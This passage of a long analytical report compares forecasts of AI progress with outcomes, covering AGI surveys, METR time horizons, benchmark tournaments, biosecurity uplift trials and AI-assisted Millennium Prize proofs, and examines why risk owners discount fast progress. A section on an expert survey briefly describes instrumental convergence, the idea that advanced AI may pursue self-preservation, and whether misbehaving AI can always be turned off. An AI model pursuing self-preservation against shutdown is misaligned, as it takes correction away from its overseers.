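The panel's date also depends on when its members will agree that AGI has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will need five years to accept this, should answer 2045. The date is also conditional on the members agreeing this century. The security practitioners gave their dates without these conditions.

Nobody has measured how many years each difference adds, but wording can easily move a date by decades. The panel's experts gave dates for eight-hour software tasks and AGI that are 20 years apart, and the AI researchers' dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart. An 18-year gap between forecasts that use such different definitions needn't reflect any disagreement about AI.

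Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their respondents' dates with those of professional forecasters, citing a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the Metaculus question is about the first "weakly general" AI, which is a lower standard. The panel's superforecasters, who have some of the best forecasting records, gave 2047 for the stricter definition. Forecasting Research Institute staff also co-wrote the security report, so the 2032 and 2050 dates come partly from the same organisation.

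Recruitment probably explains some of the gap too, since the security survey drew on its organisers' own contacts. A reader commenting on another survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, argues that people selected for their concern about AI probably also expect AGI sooner.

The panel allows only a partial test of this explanation, because its first three surveys didn't ask for a date for AGI. Almost all the security respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and so have the 119 policy specialists on the panel. If such work by itself led people to expect AGI early, those specialists should expect faster progress than the panel's computer scientists and economists. In those three surveys, they didn't consistently do so. The field people work in therefore probably matters less than who agrees to take part.

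Timing explains the least of the 18-year gap, though it might account for a few years. The two surveys overlapped by twelve days, but the security survey stayed open for two more months, during which Anthropic released new models. News can move forecasts. AI researchers brought their median date forward by 13 years between a 2022 survey and the next, according to PYMNTS. But when the expert panel repeated its question about AI's impact after nine months, 74% of participants answered within one level of their earlier response.

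Half of the financial firms expected AGI by 2030, while the median expert on the panel gave it only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. Timing makes this gap harder to explain, because the firms answered before the panel did and before the advances of spring 2026. The firms' definition of AGI also looks at least as strict as the panel's. Probably few of the firms thought about the question for long, since it was one item in a long survey about AI in finance.

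If the security practitioners and the panel answered the same question, the practitioners would probably still give an earlier date because of how their survey recruited them, but the gap might be a few years instead of 18. Even that smaller gap would contradict the common assumption that practitioners lag behind the experts, though only for practitioners who already work on AI.

### The missing comparison

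No published study appears to ask company boards and AI experts the same question about AI progress. The expert panel has no group of directors, risk officers or supervisors. Its industry members mostly build AI, and its policy members mostly work at think tanks. The surveys of directors don't ask for dates, and the takeaways that Brandt and Segal report from foreign policy experts don't include dates for AI capabilities either.

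Any claim that boards expect less of AI than experts do is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. If directors think like the public, they expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks about seven years later than experts do. But some chief executives complain that their boards overestimate AI, and if they are right, directors may expect it sooner. A company that needs three years to build a control against such an AI would start in 2027 if it planned around the experts' date and in 2034 if it planned around the public's.

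Someone could settle this fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred directors the eight-hour-task question. It is short and concrete, and METR's measurements will eventually show who was right, whereas the AGI question needs a long definition and may take decades to resolve. The directors would need the same background information as the panel, including the latest time horizon. Otherwise, if they predicted a late date, it might only be because they didn't know how far AI had already come.

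## Whose forecasts of AI progress have proved right?

One way to choose between such different forecasts is to check who has been right before. The record is short because most of the forecasting questions that researchers have asked about AI won't have answers until 2030 or later. So far, experts and superforecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on written and computer-based tests. Enthusiasts who expect very fast progress were more accurate over one year, but they misjudged how much money AI would make and how much the public would worry about it.

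### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried with little success to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

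Three of the AI questions were about the best scores language models would reach on well-known tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

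| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Going by the superforecasters' estimates, the chance that all four outcomes would happen was at most 2.3%, and going by the experts' it was at most 8.6%, because a set of events can't be more likely than its least likely member, however closely they are linked. If the outcomes had been independent, the chances would have been about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500, but they were far from independent, since the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

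The experts did better on AI, but the climate results make it less likely that insight was the reason. The median climate expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The AI and climate experts were different people, but people who devote a career to a technology may tend to be hopeful about it, and the AI experts may have been more accurate for that reason.

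Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, members of both groups did no better than mechanical rules that predict either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits mechanical rules, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

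In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he ran a follow-up for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress both times, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

### A year of forecasts by people who expected fast progress

The people most excited or alarmed by AI may be the best at forecasting it. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, tested this by inviting its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI and the groups that ran the survey analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a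 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

About a third of respondents gave an 80% range, meaning one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how many of these ranges did contain it.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended AI research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
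| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

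The respondents forecast the benchmarks well, and better than participants in the 2022 tournament did, though they were looking only a year ahead. They were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and somewhat too high on SWE-Bench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the result upwards, so the forecast now looks more like an underestimate.

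The largest benchmark error was also the most relevant to a security chief. The median forecast for Cybench, which measures how well AI can break into computer systems, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and suggests that many hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of attracting scrutiny. This second group misjudged what companies would publish, but may have judged the models' abilities correctly.

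The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated, as it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion if they had started from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. The respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, but they still underestimated how fast customers' spending on it would grow. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

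Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate and says respondents doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

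OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 moved the median forecast for the end of 2025 from about 30% too low to about 10% too high. The model scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. People who learn about AI mainly from product launches will probably also go from underestimating progress to overestimating it.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored about as well overall as those who expected it sooner. Three of the group's own staff, who are known for expecting very fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but their worst errors came from predicting too much progress on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench. The group remarks that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030. But people with later dates were just as accurate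 about the benchmarks, so the results give no reason to prefer 2030 to 2040.

### Virologists on paper and novices in the laboratory

The gap between forecasts and results was wider in biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters when AI would reach various dangerous abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

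The experts had also estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. By their own reasoning, the lower figure was out of date almost at once. A health ministry that copied 0.3% into its risk register would have repeated the experts' mistake about AI, probably without knowing that the number depended on an assumption about AI.

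But in one laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, in some cases with the biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction of 77 forecasters was that 12% of novices would complete all three tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If the two groups were about equal in size, that means five people without AI and four with it.

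With nine successes in total, the trial rules out anything like the 27% that forecasters expected, which would have been about 21 people, though AI may still have helped a little. The 17 virologists in the sample were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but these results run against the idea that subject experts best understand AI's effect on their own field.

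The two results are compatible, because an AI can diagnose a failed experiment from a written description and still be of little use to a beginner who can't describe what is in front of them. Neither result shows how dangerous today's much stronger models are. The forecasters had overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the trial. After learning what had happened, they predicted that 7% of such novices would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These new forecasts may be too low.

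### What the expert panel expected of 2026

The expert panel that gave 2050 for AGI also made forecasts for much nearer dates, some of which have already proved too low. In November and December 2025, its members predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

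The test was too small to be strong evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commented on the post that the problem set had only 15 hard problems. Four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models combined. The experts did underestimate the best single model, but a forecast of 14% on this test means solving about two problems.

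The panel's time-horizon forecast is a better test. In spring 2026, members predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results, at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already in the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months left. In 18 days, the record had risen by 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

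METR's May figure is a minimum for the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models, so the end-of-December result will probably be well above all three medians.

The same experts expected an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, and the two answers are hard to reconcile with steady progress. The time horizon has to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, but only once every two and a half to three years to go from there to eight hours by 2030. Comparing medians is rough, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But as a group they predicted that AI would keep up its pace until about the end of the year and then progress about a quarter as fast.

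### Two Millennium Prize problems in eleven weeks

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Only one had a recognised solution when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about them in August and September 2025 for *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

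Experts who gave low probabilities argued that these problems need new concepts, while AI recombines known techniques. They also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Experts who gave high probabilities pointed to AI's olympiad medals and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal systems that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million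 lines of code, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The panel's low forecast for 2027 will almost certainly count as a good one. The question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute's rules require publication in a suitable journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that he answered 2% for 2027 mainly because of the two-year wait. Even someone who had foreseen both proofs should have given a low forecast for that year. For 2030, which left more time for recognition, Mayland said 40%, twice the panel's median.

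The question may not be settled even in 2030, because the institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. If AI only helped, five specialists must also agree that its part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". That could be hard to agree on for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. A supervisor who waits for the official outcome could learn only in 2030 about something that AI did in 2026.

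### What one early result can show

The two proofs are consistent with the experts' 60% for 2040, since the experts thought such a result more likely than not by then and their forecast didn't imply that it would come late. Assuming that recognition comes in time, the proofs are evidence against the 20% for 2030, but as with the NCSC's "unlikely" events, a single result can't show that the forecast was wrong.

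One result can shift trust from one forecaster to another. A quarter of the panel's experts gave the event a 10% chance or less of happening by 2030, and another quarter gave it 50% or more. Suppose a risk manager had thought an expert at 10% and an expert at 50% equally likely to be the better judge. The second expert thought the event five times as likely as the first did, so once it happens the manager should favour the second by five to one. Had nothing happened by 2030, the odds would have moved towards the first expert by only 90 to 50, because the second had also given that outcome a 50% chance.

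A collection of early surprises can also mislead. In 2026, a question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can be resolved only if AI has already done it, and the failures can't be counted until 2040. If perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 achievements a 10% chance of arriving early, about ten will, and newspapers will concentrate on those ten. The virology result has this problem. The biosecurity study covered thirteen scenarios for AI's abilities, and if participants had given each a 10% chance of coming true by 2025, they should have expected one or two to do so.

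Forecasts for a fixed, near date avoid this trap, because success and failure become known on the same day. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, the panel's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. The mathematician Terence Tao had also expected a longer wait, recently speculating that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

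People inside OpenAI were surprised too. On 1 September the company set its new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and a week later its Navier-Stokes proof was public. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

### Which errors are systematic?

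The best-supported pattern is that forecasters underestimate AI's scores on computer-based tests. They did so in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament, Cybench and the panel's forecasts for 2026. All of these had fixed dates, so the pattern can't be the result of counting only the milestones that AI reached early. It has also continued for several years, even though forecasters could see that their earlier forecasts had been too low. The choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates it somewhat, because researchers tend to write questions about tests that AI companies are already trying to beat.

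Forecasters have made the opposite error, expecting too much, where success depends on physical work or on how people react. They overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory and how concerned the American public would be about it. This pattern is based on far fewer results, and revenue is an exception, because customers spent much more than even enthusiasts predicted. A hospital should therefore assume that the dates experts predict are probably too late for AI that finds flaws in its software, but it has less reason to assume this for AI that lets amateurs make pathogens.

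In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He estimated that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in the result, though he also found that his own forecasts for 2026 had been too cautious.

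Many risk owners discount forecasts from executives who sell AI, because those executives have an incentive to promise a lot. Over these 18 months, a risk owner who used the forecasts but allowed for delays of up to a year would have done better than one who ignored them.

### Is that a reason to defer to the experts?

The experts' forecasts in 2022 were more accurate than the superforecasters', but the difference would hardly have changed what an institution did. The experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that occurred, which is about where "unlikely" begins on the scale British intelligence analysts use, so a committee that prepares only for likely events would have made the same plans with either group's forecasts.

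The experts' advantage has not lasted. AI experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contests, and virologists did worse than superforecasters in forecasting the laboratory trial. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did. The experts' lead on four linked questions from 2022 is weak grounds for trusting their forecasts in 2027.

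An institution's choice of expert also matters. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A board that consults one expert may hear a 30% chance or an 81% chance of the same event. An inexpensive remedy is to take the median of many forecasts, which in the tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Asking an AI model costs even less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its general test of forecasting. But superforecasters have a poor record on AI itself, so matching them may not mean that a model can forecast AI progress well.

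The current trend is a better starting point, since no group in the tournament beat it. METR's time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If it doubles every seven months, the pace the experts expected for the rest of the year, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Trends can also fail, as the straight-line forecast of Remote Labor Index scores did. The trend is still the more useful default, because anyone who expects AI progress to slow then has to explain why.

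Sarma and colleagues argue that too few of forecasters' predictions have been settled to justify planning around a single date. They advise institutions to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider, such as an AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. For a security chief whose new control takes three years to build, an AI completing eight-hour software tasks would be a more useful signal, though even then it might be too late to start building.

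## Why do risk owners discount fast AI progress, and when is that reasonable?

Many institutions plan as if AI will improve slowly, although forecasters have underestimated its progress more often than they have overestimated it. At least six explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from students, programmers or forecasters and may not hold for boards or regulators. Some are also good reasons for doubt, at least for certain risks.

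| Explanation | Evidence about risk owners | Evidence about other people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They underestimate exponential growth | None | Laboratory experiments | Strong in the laboratory, untested on boards and regulators |
| They judge AI by the last model they used | Directors' experience of AI is narrow | Single releases have moved people's expectations | Moderate |
| They remember failed predictions | None | The failures are real, but their influence is unknown | Weak |
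| They depend on vendors for information | Security practitioners say so | Independent testers have the same problem | Strong on the dependence, weak on its effect |
| Admitting a risk creates a duty to act | Only that the incentive exists | None | Weak |
| Risk processes ask for past losses | Risk managers ranked AI high despite few recorded losses | None | Mixed |

### Habits of mind

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) showed people an invented pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did daily experience of things that grow.

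A risk committee could make the same mistake with AI. If a time horizon of three hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 32 hours in two years. Someone who adds three hours every seven months gets about 13 hours. The experimenters had fixed the growth rule in advance, so every low guess was wrong. But real growth often slows, and a director who guesses low may be allowing for that.

The evidence that people judge AI by the latest model is mostly anecdotal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI's economic effects to be gradual, saw interest in their work surge after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model had disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they ask how reliable anyone's evidence can be if a single product changes their view of the whole trajectory. OpenAI's o3 had earlier shifted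 forecasts toward faster progress. Directors may be especially prone to this error because many know AI mainly from preparing for board meetings.

Failed predictions are a better reason for doubt. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training them. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. They explain that developers had to expand testing on real roads gradually because mistakes there are dangerous. Hacking doesn't have this limit, because an AI can fail thousands of times on a copy of a bank's software without hurting anyone. A security chief who expects AI to improve at hacking as slowly as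 it did at driving is therefore relying on a poor comparison.

### Habits of institutions

The US security practitioners' complaint about relying on vendors also applies, though less strongly, to specialist testers. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

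In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing software. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work alone for long periods. A risk owner could likewise discount the company's claim without discarding it. Dependence on vendors doesn't by itself explain why people would expect too little progress, since a customer who trusted the vendor would expect too much.

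Admitting a risk can also be inconvenient. At the invented bank, raising the likelihood score for voice cloning by one point would bring the risk to the level that requires action, and the head of telephone banking would have to find money for a replacement. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warning signs, so a written forecast makes inaction harder to defend later. But Delaware law can also penalise a board that has no system for learning about serious risks, so keeping quiet carries legal risk too.

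If the duty to act makes people reluctant to predict fast progress, they should predict faster progress in private than in documents they sign. The gap between surveys of officials and official documents is consistent with this, but it could equally come from the lawyers and committees who edit the documents.

Risk processes that require evidence of past losses tend to underrate new dangers, which have not yet caused any. AI's high rank in Allianz's survey suggests that people worry about it anyway, but without past losses as evidence, they may find it hard to justify a risk score or a budget.

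### Do sceptics know less about AI?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Only 21% said they knew the AI safety concept of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. The less familiar respondents were with this idea, the more they agreed that warnings of catastrophic risk from advanced AI are generally overstated.

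The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference looks larger when experts are split by whether they knew about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people. Of those who knew about it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlation between the two can't show that. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Respondents' jobs may also explain both their familiarity and their views. About one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of these came from a single fellowship. They learn the vocabulary at work, and many probably chose the field because they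 were already worried. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Those ten or so people could account for much of the weak correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

One part of the study could have shown cause and effect, because Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Views hardly changed, whichever text people read. This doesn't settle whether familiarity changes people's views, because reading for a few minutes is different from years of familiarity, and only 87 people reached and answered the follow-up questions.

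The results are even harder to apply to risk owners. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted took part, and the survey was mostly about the dangers of AI rather than how fast it is improving. A risk officer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may still have a very good idea of the pace of AI progress.

### The argument from slow adoption

The best case for discounting fast AI progress is that its economic effects could still come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method changes little until someone builds products with it, organisations adopt them and people change the way they work. Because each step can only happen so quickly, they expect large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

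Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of them rely on decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models can fail in ways that are hard to catch. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

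Habit also limits how quickly people and companies put AI to use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their plants around production lines and reorganised the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why companies adopting AI should avoid a similar effort.

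The argument has held up well on jobs and growth. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts this part of their case, although he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. AI's work is also still less useful than test scores suggest. In March 2026, METR reported that about half of the AI-written code that passes a well-known benchmark's tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers. Hong found that even the two highest-ranked models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

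One of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. This looks less secure because several models have since roughly matched superforecasters on a general test of forecasting, but it stands for now because they have not meaningfully outperformed them.

The companies that build AI are the most likely exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model before anyone else. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when METR includes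 other companies' models. If it is roughly right, risk owners should expect AI capabilities to grow faster, but hospitals and insurers would still take years to reorganise around them.

### The developers whom AI slowed down

Sceptics can also point to a controlled experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. *IACDM* (2026), a paper about methods for writing software with AI, summarises the results. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

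The study included so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an assistant to add. METR (2025) was much more confident that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI". If skilled programmers can't tell whether a tool has just saved them time, a director's impression after a week with a chatbot is very weak evidence, whether it is good or bad.

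METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR's trial probably underestimated AI's benefits because the developers who gain most from AI wouldn't work without it. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

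METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on how the question was worded. The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to build.

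METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know most about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of the seven, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task and can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it does show how much can change between two models from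 the same year. The developers in the 2025 trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so a board that cites their slowdown in December 2026 is judging AI by tools several generations old.

### Do policymakers overrate AGI?

Policymakers may instead be too willing to believe in fast AI progress. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that AI companies need the promise of AGI to attract investment, and that politicians with hard problems are eager to believe in a machine that will solve them. The term is also so loosely defined that companies can present almost any new product as a step towards AGI. The head of Anthropic has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while the head of Microsoft's AI division has suggested that any system able to turn $100,000 into $1 million would qualify.

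*Position* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that making AGI the goal of AI research leads people to choose worse goals. Salvaggio, who helped write the paper, draws on it in his own work. One trap he describes is postponing decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easier, as when people accept higher energy use because AGI will supposedly solve climate change. Risk owners can fall into this trap too. A hospital that expects AGI by 2030 might put off replacing its old computers until AI can do it cheaply, which would leave it poorly protected in the meantime.

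To argue that AGI isn't near, Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about whether scaling would work, not when AGI would arrive, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect new ideas to produce AGI by 2030.

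The evidence about policymakers themselves is thinner. Salvaggio's main example is an interview in which a journalist and a former White House adviser moved between several definitions of AGI. Policymakers do discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 on the warning signs of AGI and how to prepare for it. But the federation held the forum with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and people can attend such an event without expecting AGI soon. There is also weak evidence that policymakers are sceptical. An adviser quoted second-hand in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on a website that warns of superintelligence, said in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe companies that said they were building it.

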